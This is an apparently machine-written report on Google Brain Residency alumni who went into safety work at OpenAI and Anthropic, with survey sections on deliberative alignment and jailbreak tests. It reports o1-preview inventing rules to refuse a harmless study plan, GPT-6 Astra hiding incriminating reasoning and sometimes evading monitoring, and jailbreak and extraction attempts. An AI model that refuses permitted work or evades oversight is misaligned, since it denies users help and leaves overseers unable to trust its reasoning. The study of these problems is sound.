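The biggest safety gain was on the harder requests, where unsafe answers fell from 28.7% to 8%. o1 also answered slightly more of the harmless questions in XSTest, which suggests that it didn't improve simply by refusing more of everything. On requests with pictures, o1 refused very few of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o had refused about half. But o1 gave unsafe answers to 4% of the harmful ones, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.

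A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to break its rules. One of the hardest tests at the time was StrongReject, which tries many known jailbreaks on each harmful request. OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, so a model could not score well by resisting only the weak ones. OpenAI (2025) reported in a system card that o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model also trained with deliberative alignment, scored 0.73, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o.

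o3-mini's other results were less impressive. GPT-4o already scored 0.97 or more on three easier collections of jailbreaks, so there was little room to improve. On XSTest, both models answered 88% of the harmless questions. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o by then, and the new version avoided unsafe answers to 80% of the harder requests, compared with 90% for o3-mini.

OpenAI also had human testers write prompts they expected to produce harmful answers and compare the models without knowing which was which. Other testers who rated the same conversations preferred o3-mini to GPT-4o on safety about 83% of the time. But o3-mini refused 56% of the prompts, compared with 34% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI noted that not all of the prompts deserved a refusal. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from extra caution.

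The difference almost disappeared in an open contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Contestants' attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time against a near-final version of o3-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o, and 1.9% against the larger o1. The contest is a useful check on the StrongReject scores because people who can invent new attacks are a more realistic threat than a fixed list of old ones.

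None of these comparisons isolates the effect of deliberative alignment, because o1 and o3-mini also differ from GPT-4o in general reasoning ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that o1 did somewhat better on safety when it used more computation to reason. This suggests that the reasoning helped, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from teaching the model the rules.

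### Invented rules and wrong goals

A model that recalls rules from memory can also misremember them. For the o1 system card, OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought and answers for signs of deception. GPT-4o flagged 180 (0.17%). In 91 of those, o1-preview had invented a rule and withheld information because of it.

In one such case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that universities warn applicants against cheating with AI, concluded that writing the plan would be a kind of academic doping, and refused. OpenAI did not consider this real deception or attribute the invented rules to deliberative alignment, but they are a plausible side effect of training a model to look for a relevant rule before it answers.

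Mowshowitz thought that the method worked well for everyday safety and that most jailbreaks he had seen in use would fail against a model that first reasoned about what the user really wanted. He also pointed out that the test jailbreaks targeted models without this training, so attackers might find new ones that exploited the chain of thought.

His larger objection was to relying on deliberative alignment as the main alignment strategy, which he wrote would "scare the hell out of me". A model can know the rules without following them as their writers intended. He argued that deliberative alignment helps a model with good intentions avoid mistakes, but that a model with the wrong goals would only get better at pursuing them. Because one model writes the training examples and another judges them, a flaw in the rules or the starting model could grow during training. People check the results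 afterwards, but they can catch only the faults they recognise.

One of his readers raised the more practical problem that rules written in plain language rarely specify how to handle uncertainty. A model might have to choose between an action with a small chance of breaking a major rule and one that will almost certainly break a minor rule, and a list of prohibitions does not settle which is worse.

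Guan and colleagues wrote in their paper that more advanced models might develop goals their developers did not intend, or might seek resources and try to preserve themselves to achieve the goals they had been given. Their 2024 results showed that better reasoning could improve safety, but they warned that this trend might not last.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) later found that models trained this way can keep unsafe behaviour from the base model, the version before safety training. It proposes a way to reduce this behaviour while the model is answering, without retraining it.

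### Use of the method since 2024

After o1, OpenAI continued to use deliberative alignment to teach o3 and o4-mini to reason about safety rules, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes an approach OpenAI added with GPT-5, called safe completions. It focuses more on whether the answer is safe than on whether to refuse, so the model can help with the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous details.

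By 2026 the main idea had become a normal part of how OpenAI trains its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes models that use reasoning to follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies, and reports how often they produce safe completions. It is unconfirmed whether the training still follows the exact steps that Guan and colleagues described. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a general document about how its models should behave, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a target for training and evaluation.

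OpenAI has also tried to deal with attackers who adapt. It trained GPT-6 Astra on attacks generated by other AI systems, much as researchers at Brain had once trained image classifiers on adversarial examples. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an automated attacker that was not used in training. OpenAI reported high refusal rates on these tests and took them as evidence that the model could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

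However, chains of thought have become less reliable as evidence of what a model is doing. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. So a chain of thought that cites the right rule does not prove that the rule determined the answer. Guan has since studied how well people and other models can monitor a model's reasoning.

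### Jason Wei and the move to reasoning models

Wei's route to OpenAI was shorter than Guan's. On his CV, Wei lists fourteen months as an AI resident at Google Brain, from October 2020 to December 2021, which is within the longer maximum Google introduced for the 2020 class. He then spent another fourteen months in regular research jobs at Google before joining OpenAI in February 2023.

He also learned things at Google that were directly useful at OpenAI. In October 2021, while he was still a resident, he and his colleagues announced FLAN, a language model trained on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction. This training, called instruction tuning, made the model better at following instructions for tasks it had not seen, and it became a standard part of post-training.

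Google announced another of Wei's projects, chain-of-thought prompting, in May 2022, five months after his residency ended. The researchers showed a language model a few problems with the working written out, and the model wrote out its own working for new problems, which made it better at reasoning. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason this way without needing examples in the prompt.

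On his home page, Wei names o1 as his work at OpenAI in 2024 and mentions demonstrating it on puzzles and on coding a video game. He does not describe himself as a safety researcher. The deliberative alignment paper lists him tenth of fifteen authors, and his exact contribution is unconfirmed. The method requires models that reason well, so he may be listed mainly for his work on those models.

In Wei's case, safety is hard to separate from capabilities, meaning what a model can do. The ability to reason made deliberative alignment possible but also made the models better at potentially dangerous tasks. OpenAI rated a version of o3-mini without safety training as a medium risk for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Wei was at OpenAI in late 2024, but whether he still works there is unconfirmed.

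### Safety researchers from Google's regular staff

Christopher Choquette-Choo works on OpenAI's Alignment team, according to his page at MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering AI safety. He studies privacy and attacks on language models, including the risk that a model will memorise and repeat private information from its training data. He previously worked on the same subjects as a research scientist at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, where he led privacy and security tests for their most advanced models. The page does not list a residency, so whether he was a resident is unconfirmed.

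Beutel held more senior jobs at both companies. On a personal page, Beutel describes leading OpenAI's safety research, including safety training, robustness, oversight and interpretability. Beutel also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper. Before joining OpenAI, Beutel was a senior staff research scientist at Google Research and helped lead a team on responsible machine learning. The page lists a doctorate in computer science and an internship at Google, but no residency.

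Beutel worked at Google before leading safety research at OpenAI, but seems to have joined Google as an established researcher, after a doctorate elsewhere. Beutel's move to OpenAI is evidence that people took safety experience there from Google, but not that the Brain Residency produced that experience.

### Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were in the 2016 class, as Dean and Phillips recorded at the time. They are usually associated with post-training at OpenAI and with Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Their individual roles at OpenAI and the dates of any moves between the two companies are unconfirmed.

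Their work as residents was not about safety. Zoph and Quoc Le used one neural network to design others, and the designs it found for processing sequences outperformed a widely used human design on several tasks. Zoph and another resident, Irwan Bello, later used a similar method to search for better ways of training networks.

Metz worked on generative adversarial networks, which are often unstable to train. Metz's method let the image-generating network account for how the opposing network would respond over the next few training steps, rather than only for that network's current state.

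Schoenholz worked with Justin Gilmer on a theory that predicts which very deep networks can be trained. They compared its predictions with the accuracy of real networks, hoping to replace many trial runs with a calculation.

Some of this experience would still be useful in post-training. Zoph's network learned by proposing a design, receiving a score and adjusting to get higher scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works in the same general way, with answers in place of designs. But a researcher can use it to make a model safer, more pleasant or better at programming.

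Nachum, who also worked on reinforcement learning in the 2016 class, similarly has a residency on record but no confirmed work at OpenAI.

### Whether post-training counts as safety research

The case for counting post-training as safety research is that it largely determines how safe a model is in use. OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities show this. To find out what o3-mini could do if it didn't refuse, OpenAI made unreleased research versions with different post-training, which taught the model to be helpful even when the answer would be unsafe. The released model had learned from much the same data but had additional safety training, so it refused many of the same requests.

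The same training can also make a model both safer and more useful. When instructions conflict, OpenAI trains its models to follow the company's own instructions first, then those of the developer who built the product, then those of the user. In one test, a user tried to trick a model acting as a mathematics tutor into giving away an answer it had been instructed to withhold.

When those instructions were in the system message, GPT-4o kept the answer secret 33% of the time and o1 95% of the time. GPT-4o's score rose to 62% after OpenAI gave it similar training. A tutoring company needs models to follow such instructions, and so does anyone who wants a model to keep to its safety rules when a user argues with it.

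OpenAI's more recent results strengthen the case. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover, and kept the improvement when people tried to undermine it. If post-training can change a model's general character, it may be one of the most important kinds of alignment research.

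But much post-training has other aims, which sometimes conflict with safety. In the o1 system card, OpenAI warned that training a model to satisfy users could make it too agreeable or lead it to give inaccurate answers. Someone who made a model more popular might therefore have made it less safe.

OpenAI's procedures treat post-training and safety training as separate. Deliberative alignment starts with a model that has been trained to be helpful but not to be safe, so the people who built that model post-trained it without training it for safety. Counting them as safety researchers would also make the category too broad to be useful, because it would include nearly everyone who helped turn a language model into a product.

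A researcher's goal and measure of success therefore identify safety research better than the stage of training does. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI made changes to improve alignment at several stages, starting with the choice of data for the main training run, and it built stricter rules for users under 18 into post-training. Work aimed at reducing unsafe answers, deception or successful jailbreaks is safety research, but work that uses the same methods to raise coding scores or make users happier is not.

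Guan's work on deliberative alignment clearly meets this standard. Wei's work on o1 does not, though his contribution to the deliberative alignment paper might. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz may or may not meet it, and anyone who led a whole post-training team would have been responsible for both safety research and other work. Without a record of what they did, it would be wrong to call them safety researchers just because their team's work affected safety.

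### Policy work at OpenAI

It is unconfirmed whether any former resident has worked on public policy at OpenAI. Guan did technical research on training models to follow the "safety policies" in deliberative alignment, which are OpenAI's rules for its models, not proposals for governments.

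## How many residents reached safety work at the two companies

At least nine former Brain residents have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, and at least three of them have done safety research there. Most of the other six may have worked on post-training, or appear well down the author list of a safety paper. Whether they count as having done safety work depends on the rule. The table gives three rules, each of which includes everyone who meets the one above it.

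| Rule | Who counts |
|---|---|
| Strict | A resident who worked on a safety or interpretability team at either company, or was a main author of a safety or interpretability paper there |
| Wider | Also a resident who worked on post-training there, or was a minor author of such a paper |
| Widest | Any resident who has had any job at either company |

A residency counts as confirmed if the person's own page, an employer or a paper records it. The count includes past employees of either company, because people change jobs too often for a count of current staff to mean much.

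Barret Zoph's career shows how a count of OpenAI's current staff can depend on its date. He spent six years at Google Brain before leaving for OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*, and later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI hired him back in January 2026, along with Luke Metz and Samuel Schoenholz, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported. That August he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research, according to Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). A count would therefore have included him in the spring of 2026, but not on New Year's Day or at the end of the year.

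### The 2016 class

The 2016 class is the easiest to count because Google gave its exact size, 27, and named many of its members. No complete list is public, but five kinds of record together give 23 names:

- Dean and Phillips marked residents with asterisks in their list of papers, which gives 17 names. George Tucker has an asterisk on one version of a paper but not on the other.
- Metz and Liu add Yun Liu, Melody Guan and Corey Lynch.
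- Raffel described his own year in the programme.
- Ryan Dahl also wrote about being in the first class.
- DeepAI's *Alex Irpan*, a short biography, says that Irpan completed the residency in 2017. Google's list of residency publications includes one of his papers.

That leaves four people unnamed. Google's publication list doesn't identify them because it doesn't mark which authors were residents. Dieterich Lawson, who has four entries on the list, is a plausible candidate. Raffel also credited a paper by Lawson to "fellow residents and other colleagues", but Lawson could have been one of the colleagues.

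| Members of the 2016 class | Work at OpenAI or Anthropic | Rule met |
|---|---|---|
| Melody Guan | First author on deliberative alignment, OpenAI | Strict |
| Azalia Mirhoseini | Minor author on Constitutional AI, Anthropic | Wider |
| Luke Metz, Samuel Schoenholz, Barret Zoph | Jobs at OpenAI; work on post-training unconfirmed | Widest |
| Ofir Nachum | Unconfirmed | None yet |
| Irwan Bello, Denny Britz, Akosua Busia, Jasmine Collins, Ryan Dahl, Justin Gilmer, David Ha, Alex Irpan, Yun Liu, Corey Lynch, Augustus Odena, Gabriel Pereyra, Hieu Pham, Colin Raffel, Cinjon Resnick, George Tucker, Kelvin Xu | None confirmed | None yet |

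Dividing by the full class of 27 gives:

strict: 1 ÷ 27 ≈ 4%

wider: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

widest: 5 ÷ 27 ≈ 19%

With only 27 residents, each one changes the result by almost four percentage points. If Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all worked on post-training at OpenAI, the wider figure would rise to 19%, the same as the widest figure. If Nachum has worked there, the widest figure would rise to 22%. Dividing by the 23 named residents instead of all 27 makes much less difference: the three figures become 4%, 9% and 22%.

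The larger uncertainty concerns the 17 people in the last row. Most of their 2026 employers are unconfirmed, so the table does not rule out that some of them worked at either company, and all these percentages are minimums. If two of them had done safety research there, the strict figure would rise from 4% to 11%.

### Later classes

Four more former residents have confirmed jobs at the two companies: Stanislav Fort and Jacob Austin at Anthropic, and Jason Wei and Christopher Choquette-Choo at OpenAI. Wei and probably Austin were in the 2020 class, while the classes of the other two are unconfirmed.

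Neither Christopher A. Choquette-Choo's MATS biography nor his current homepage mentions his residency, but an older version of the homepage, from when he worked at Google DeepMind, lists an earlier position as "AI Resident at Google". He now works on OpenAI's Alignment team, so he meets the strict rule.

Daniel Freeman would meet it too, for his interpretability work at Anthropic, but his residency is unconfirmed.

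| Rule | Confirmed residents, all classes | Total | Total if every uncertain case counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Guan, Fort, Choquette-Choo | 3 | 4, with Freeman |
| Wider | Also Mirhoseini and Wei | 5 | 9, with Freeman, Metz, Schoenholz and Zoph |
| Widest | Also Austin, Metz, Schoenholz and Zoph | 9 | 11, with Freeman and Nachum |

Six of the nine worked at OpenAI and three at Anthropic. All nine did a doctorate, worked at Google or held some other position between the residency and joining either company. No resident is known to have gone straight from the programme to either company.

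These totals can't be turned into a percentage of all residents because nobody outside Google knows how many there were. Meckley gave a figure of nearly 100 in 2019, which is most naturally read as the size of a single class but could be a running total. The first two classes had about 62 residents together, so a 2018 class of about 35 would have brought the total to just under 100.

The programme trained roughly 360 people if the classes of 2018, 2019 and 2020 each had about 100 residents, but fewer than 170 if each had about 35.

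Blockchain.News' *How the Google Brain Residency Program Shapes Top AI Talent* (2025) says the residency had more than 300 alumni as of 2023. That would fit the larger estimate, but the article gives no source for it. The article also misdates Dean and Phillips's January 2017 post to June 2017 and describes the residency as if it were still running. Google or someone who ran the programme should confirm the figure before anyone uses it as a denominator.

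Even a reliable total would not give a true rate. Three out of 300 is 1%, but that figure would count residents whose careers are unknown as never having done safety work at either company.

### Former residents as a share of safety researchers

Another way to judge the residency's importance is to start with people doing safety work and ask how many were residents.

| Group | People | Confirmed former residents | Share |
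|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of *Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) | 15 | Guan, Wei | 13% |
| Authors of *Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2022) | 51 | Fort, Mirhoseini | 4% |
| OpenAI's safety mentors at MATS | 18 | Choquette-Choo | 6% |

The deliberative alignment paper is relevant here because a former resident led the work, so its 13% is probably too high to represent OpenAI's safety researchers in general. The share for the Constitutional AI paper is probably too low to represent Anthropic's, because its author list includes many people who aren't safety researchers.

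MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a research placement in which newcomers work with one or two mentors from OpenAI on subjects such as monitoring AI agents, interpretability and resistance to attacks. These mentors are a fairer sample because OpenAI and MATS had no reason to choose them for their connection to Google. However, the list of mentors is tentative and includes only people willing to supervise someone.

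Four of the 18 mentors' biographies mention a completed doctorate, and a fifth mentor is on leave from a doctoral program. Two mentors came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, one had directed a student AI safety group at Harvard, and another had worked on Facebook's reinforcement learning platform before his doctorate. Two biographies mention earlier work at Google. Choquette-Choo's leaves out his time as a research scientist there, so other mentors may also have left out a residency or a Google job.

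Former residents almost certainly make up a smaller share of the two companies' staff than they did in 2022. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported estimates by Zeki Data, a British data company, that the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic. At Anthropic's rate, a workforce becomes 16 times as large in three years. The residency probably admitted nobody after 2020, so the number of former residents available to hire could not grow with the companies.

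### Who is easy to find

Most of the 23 identified residents from the 2016 class are known from their papers, and the rest from their blog posts or because Google featured them. The four unidentified residents are probably less likely to have become prominent researchers, but they could easily have become engineers on a safety team, where they might never appear near the top of an author list.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic also attract more attention than people at a hospital or a small software company. Several news outlets covered Zoph's job change, for example. People at famous AI companies are therefore overrepresented among the residents whose current employers are known, and dividing the nine known cases by the size of that group would overstate the share.

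Other gaps make the totals too low. People tend to drop short early jobs from their biographies as they gain experience, and Choquette-Choo did this with his residency. Anyone whose older page has disappeared would be missing from the count.

Job titles don't help much either. Eleven of OpenAI's 18 mentors have some version of the title "Member of Technical Staff", which OpenAI gives to people doing very different work. One of the eleven, James Campbell, works on models' personality, post-training and personalisation. He would meet the strict rule if being on the safety team's list were enough, but might meet only the wider one if he were classified by his projects. A former resident with the same title and a shorter biography would be impossible to classify.

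### Other ways into safety work

Programmes designed for safety research send a much larger share of their participants into it. MATS's main programme pairs each participant with an established researcher for 12 weeks. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a call for applications on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports 446 fellows over four years, with about 80% of alumni working directly in AI safety or security, which would be around 350 people. About 10% have helped found a safety organisation.

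The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for about four months with guidance from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on safety, and that others went on to safety work elsewhere. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort. The figures are compatible, but Anthropic's is more useful here because it measures how many fellows took the job.

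OpenAI's own residency is the most obvious comparison for Google's, but the share of its residents who moved into safety work is unconfirmed.

Both companies also hire experienced people directly from Google. Zeki estimated that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Together that is 39%, compared with 21% for Meta. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. Nolan does not say how many people left or how many of them worked on safety.

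| Route | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Residency, 2016 class | Safety research at OpenAI or Anthropic at any time since | At least 4% |
| MATS | Work in AI safety or security at any organisation | About 80% |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Full-time safety work at Anthropic | Over 35% |
| Staff leaving Google DeepMind | Any job at OpenAI or Anthropic | 39% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the routes. The MATS figure includes safety work anywhere, while the residency figure includes only work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Google DeepMind figure includes only people who left, whereas many residents stayed at Google.

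The programmes also admit different people. Applicants to MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program already want to work on safety, while Google chose its residents for their interest in deep learning. The residency produced a few dozen general researchers a year, so one would expect only a low share to go into safety, and that doesn't mean it trained them badly.

Figures from the newer programmes have their own biases. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 responses to a survey from the third quarter of 2025, warns that successful and engaged alumni were much more likely to reply. It is unconfirmed whether MATS's 80% figure comes from that survey, but any programme that relies on alumni to report their jobs will tend to hear more from those who found good ones.

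The routes also overlap. Austin and Choquette-Choo were experienced Google DeepMind staff when they moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, so an analysis like Zeki's would record them as departing Google researchers and would not show that they had once been residents.

MATS now also has a residency, close in size and length to Google's first class. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, it takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months, pays them $155,000 to $285,000 a year and does not select them by formal title. The main difference is that MATS applicants have to propose their own safety research, while Google's residents could study almost anything in deep learning.

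### Safety research outside the two companies

Some former residents brought an interest in safety or interpretability to other employers, or developed one there. They do not count under any of the three rules, but leaving them out would make the residency look less relevant to safety than it was.

Julius Adebayo and Sara Hooker joined the 2017 class with such interests, but their later workplaces are unconfirmed. No former resident is confirmed to have gone into AI policy at any organisation.

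Daniel D. Johnson's career is better documented. He writes in *Daniel D. Johnson* that he joined Google Brain as a resident in 2019 and stayed until 2024, by which time he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. There he built Penzai and Treescope, two free tools for inspecting a trained network and displaying and changing its parts. He hoped they would make it easier to start studying how networks work and how to steer them towards safe behaviour.

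For his doctorate at the University of Toronto, Johnson studied how to make powerful models report their uncertainty accurately, so that people know when to trust an answer they cannot check. He now studies how language models adopt distinct personas at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. He would probably have met the strict rule if he had pursued the same interests at Anthropic or OpenAI.

Alex Irpan, from the 2016 class, went into safety without leaving Google. He spent eight years on its robotics team, then moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team in July 2024. He gave several reasons in *Switching to AI Safety* (Irpan, 2024), some of which had little to do with risk. He had become one of the most senior people on his team and wanted a change. He liked reinforcement learning, but robotics researchers were increasingly training robots to imitate people instead. He also expected software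 agents to become useful before general-purpose robots did.

Irpan's argument for working on safety started with everyday problems in machine learning, such as poorly chosen objectives and untested situations. Developers now cope by watching a system closely and checking its results by hand. He doubted that this would still work for systems that are better than people at a task or that produce millions of items a second.

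He also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by asking in turn how likely transformative AI is by a given date, how likely it is to develop goals, how likely those goals are to involve seeking power, and how likely it is to succeed. He arrived at about 2%, which he considered high enough to be worth working on.

Irpan wrote that safety research had not appealed to him in the early 2010s because it was so theoretical. By 2024 much more of it involved experiments, which suited his skills. He has since worked with colleagues at Google DeepMind on models that flatter users or stop following their safety training when someone rewords a prompt.

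Irpan did not credit the residency with his move to safety work at Google, which came seven years after his residency ended. A count of the 2016 class in 2023 would have listed him as a robotics researcher. If the strict rule covered Google as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, including Irpan would raise the class's total from one to two out of 27. Raffel might make it three, since he stayed at Brain to work on adversarial training.

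## Whether Google trained its rivals' safety staff without meaning to

The claim that Google accidentally trained its rivals' safety staff is true only if these people learned their skills in the residency, Google did not mean to lose them, and it was worse off when they left.

### What the residency taught

Google told applicants they could expect "significant research experience in deep learning" by the end of the year. Safety was one of many subjects residents could choose, and most chose something else.

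Safety researchers need the general skills of deep learning research, such as designing an experiment, training a model and working out why the result is wrong. But the three former residents confirmed to have done safety research at OpenAI or Anthropic all had further training first. Melody Guan went to Stanford, and Guan's paper on deliberative alignment came out seven years after the residency. The method depends on language models that reason in writing, which did not exist when Guan was a resident. Christopher Choquette-Choo studied privacy and attacks on models as a regular Google researcher, and Stanislav Fort studied unfamiliar inputs as an intern at DeepMind.

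Jason Wei worked on instruction tuning as a resident, so he learned more that he could use directly, although at OpenAI he is mainly known for reasoning models. His case suggests that the 2020 class, who arrived when language models were already powerful, could learn things that the 2016 class could not.

### What would have happened without it

Google chose the first class from more than 2,200 applicants, so the people it accepted probably had other good options. Their later success partly reflects that selection. Crediting the residency with someone's career in safety assumes that the person would otherwise have done something else.

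It is often hard to believe that residents who already had doctorates needed the program to work in machine learning research. Raffel had planned to take a postdoctoral post, which would also have kept him in the field. Jasmine Collins, who had just finished a bachelor's degree, was already considering graduate school, but told Google that the year had settled the decision and strengthened the application.

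Guan's switch from statistics to computer science is the best-documented case of a resident changing plans. Without the residency, Guan might never have become a deep learning researcher. But Guan was already interested in the social effects of AI, and many people move between statistics and machine learning because the fields overlap.

Newcomers also had more alternatives over time. One researcher told an OpenAI audience that they had lived with OpenAI staff around the time the company published GPT-2, an early language model, and that these roommates had suggested language models as a subject for a start-up. The researcher became more interested in artificial general intelligence, studied alone and then joined OpenAI through its six-month Scholars Program. OpenAI later replaced this with a six-month residency for people from outside AI who did not want a doctorate in it. Daniel Ziegler,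 already a strong programmer, had needed only about six weeks of full-time study to prepare for a job on OpenAI's safety team.

None of these programmes was open when Google's first residents arrived in June 2016, so the residency probably made the most difference to people in the first two classes who had little machine learning experience. By 2020, someone with a similar background could have applied directly to OpenAI.

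A fair test would compare residents who barely got in with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The two groups would have had similar abilities, so a difference in how many later worked on safety would be good evidence of the programme's effect. No such comparison appears to be public.

### What Google expected

Google's stated aim was to train the next generation of deep learning researchers, and Google did not say they had to work for the company. In his review of 2016, Dean described the residency under the heading "Machine Learning Community Involvement", along with a free online course and an interactive demonstration of neural networks. He described efforts to spread machine learning within Google under a separate heading and contrasted them with these "public-facing activities".

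When the first class finished in July 2017, some residents were staying at Brain and others were leaving for doctorates. Metz and Liu wrote that they "could not be more proud" to see where the residents would go next. This is good evidence that Google was comfortable losing residents to universities, but weaker evidence that it was comfortable losing them to competitors, which Metz and Liu did not mention.

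Google also wanted the residents' help. According to the Australian Computer Society, Dean told Reddit users in 2016 that he liked the residents' range of expertise, from physics to neuroscience, because people with different knowledge could do things together that none could do alone. He added that having so many young visitors led Brain to explore subjects that excited researchers elsewhere. Residents usually hoped to move into permanent jobs at Google, and many did.

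Google therefore probably expected to keep many residents and accepted that it would lose others. Nothing in these statements suggests that it planned to supply other companies with safety researchers. OpenAI was also hardly a rival when the first class arrived. It was a six-month-old non-profit whose researchers had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with colleagues from Brain, a collaboration that Dean's review described with approval. Anthropic did not yet exist, so Google could not have planned to train its staff or taken steps to avoid doing so.

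Dean posted about the residency on X in December 2025, but Blockchain.News's article about the post doesn't quote it. It is unconfirmed whether he mentioned residents who had joined rivals.

Dean did talk about departures in general that month. *AI sovereignty and talent wars won’t slow Google down, chief scientist says* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported his view that turnover was not slowing AI progress and might help more companies keep up. He said researchers who move do not take intellectual property with them, but "they know something is possible or roughly how this approach is done".

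At the same conference, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton asked Dean whether Google regretted publishing its 2017 paper on the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Dean said no, Jacobs reports in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*. Both answers fit the attitude of Dean's 2017 review, but as Google's chief scientist he was unlikely to complain in public about its losses.

Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior Google engineer. Google's chief executive said they were leaving on good terms and that Google was investing in the new company (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams*, 2026).

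### Who pays for general training

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) gives the standard economic argument for why a company should not pay for this kind of programme. General training is useful to many employers. A doctor trained at one hospital, for example, can work at any other. In a competitive market, other employers will offer the trained person a salary that reflects the new skills. The original employer has to match it, so it gains nothing from providing the training.

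Becker wrote the employer's later gain, G, as the value of the person's work in each later year, MP, minus that year's pay, W. He discounted future years at an interest rate *i*:

G = (MP₁ − W₁)/(1 + i) + (MP₂ − W₂)/(1 + i)² + …

Over the whole period, the employer breaks even when

MP₀′ + G = W₀ + C

Here W₀ is pay during training, and MP₀′ is the value of the work the trainee could have done in that time instead. C is the full cost of training, including the work that the trainee did not do. If the training is equally useful everywhere, later pay rises by as much as productivity. G is then zero, and the employer will pay only

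W₀ = MP₀′ − C

Suppose a trainee could have done $150,000 worth of work in a year, and the training costs $100,000. The employer will offer a salary of $50,000. The trainee accepts the low salary because the training leads to a higher one later, and the employer loses no money if the trainee leaves.

Deep learning research is close to Becker's perfectly general skill. Residents learned some things that were useful only at Google, such as how to work with its internal code, but most of their skills were useful at any laboratory. Google had made those skills easier to transfer by giving away TensorFlow. On Becker's theory, either the residents paid for their training by accepting lower salaries, or Google paid for it and could not expect to recover the cost. It is hard to tell how much the residents paid because what they could have earned elsewhere is unconfirmed.

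Employers do pay for general training, however. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) gives the example of German apprenticeships, in which outside boards test apprentices on skills that other firms can use. Each apprentice cost a large German firm more than 7,500 marks a year after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work.

In their explanation, changing jobs is hard because people have to search for a new employer, who may not know how good they are. The current employer can therefore pay them somewhat less than their work is worth. This alone doesn't give the employer a reason to train anyone. If an untrained person produces $100,000 a year and could earn $90,000 elsewhere, the employer can keep $10,000. If training raises those figures to $200,000 and $190,000, the employer still keeps only $10,000.

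But suppose the trained person could earn only $150,000 elsewhere. The employer can now keep $50,000 a year, $40,000 more than before, and may decide that the training is worth its cost. Economists call it wage compression when pay rises with skill but more slowly than productivity.

Acemoglu and Pischke argued in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998) that wage compression can occur because a worker's current employer knows more about their ability than other employers do. Google could watch a resident work for a year, while other companies saw mainly the finished papers. But those papers still showed competitors some of what the residents could do, so Google's information advantage was probably smaller than that of a firm whose trainees do not publish.

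The same theory allows for two stable situations: either few people leave and employers train a lot, or many leave and employers train little. The AI industry may have moved towards the second. Hemmadi reported that by 2025 Meta had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to hiring top researchers from its rivals. At those prices, a company has little chance of paying its best people much less than they are worth. This may not explain the end of the residency, since Google probably stopped taking applicants several years earlier and gave no reason.

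Booth and Zoega showed in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?* that wage compression can make firms more willing to pay for general training, but that they may pay for it without compression. Google needed far more machine learning researchers than universities were producing, which may have been another motive. A larger supply would make hiring easier for every laboratory, including Google's, even if some residents went elsewhere.

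### Non-compete agreements

Some employers protect their spending on training with non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Google could not do this in California, where most early residents worked, because Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code makes almost all such agreements void. California has had a version of this rule since 1872. Employers can still sue someone for taking trade secrets, which do not include general skills.

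A resident in Mountain View could therefore finish on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. This makes Becker's argument more relevant, because a worker who can leave freely can more easily demand full pay. Google could best protect itself by offering residents a job they preferred to the alternatives. Later residents also worked in places with different laws, including New York and Toronto.

The law also helped Google, which could hire from its competitors just as easily. Catherine Olsson, for example, moved from OpenAI to Brain.

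### A worked example

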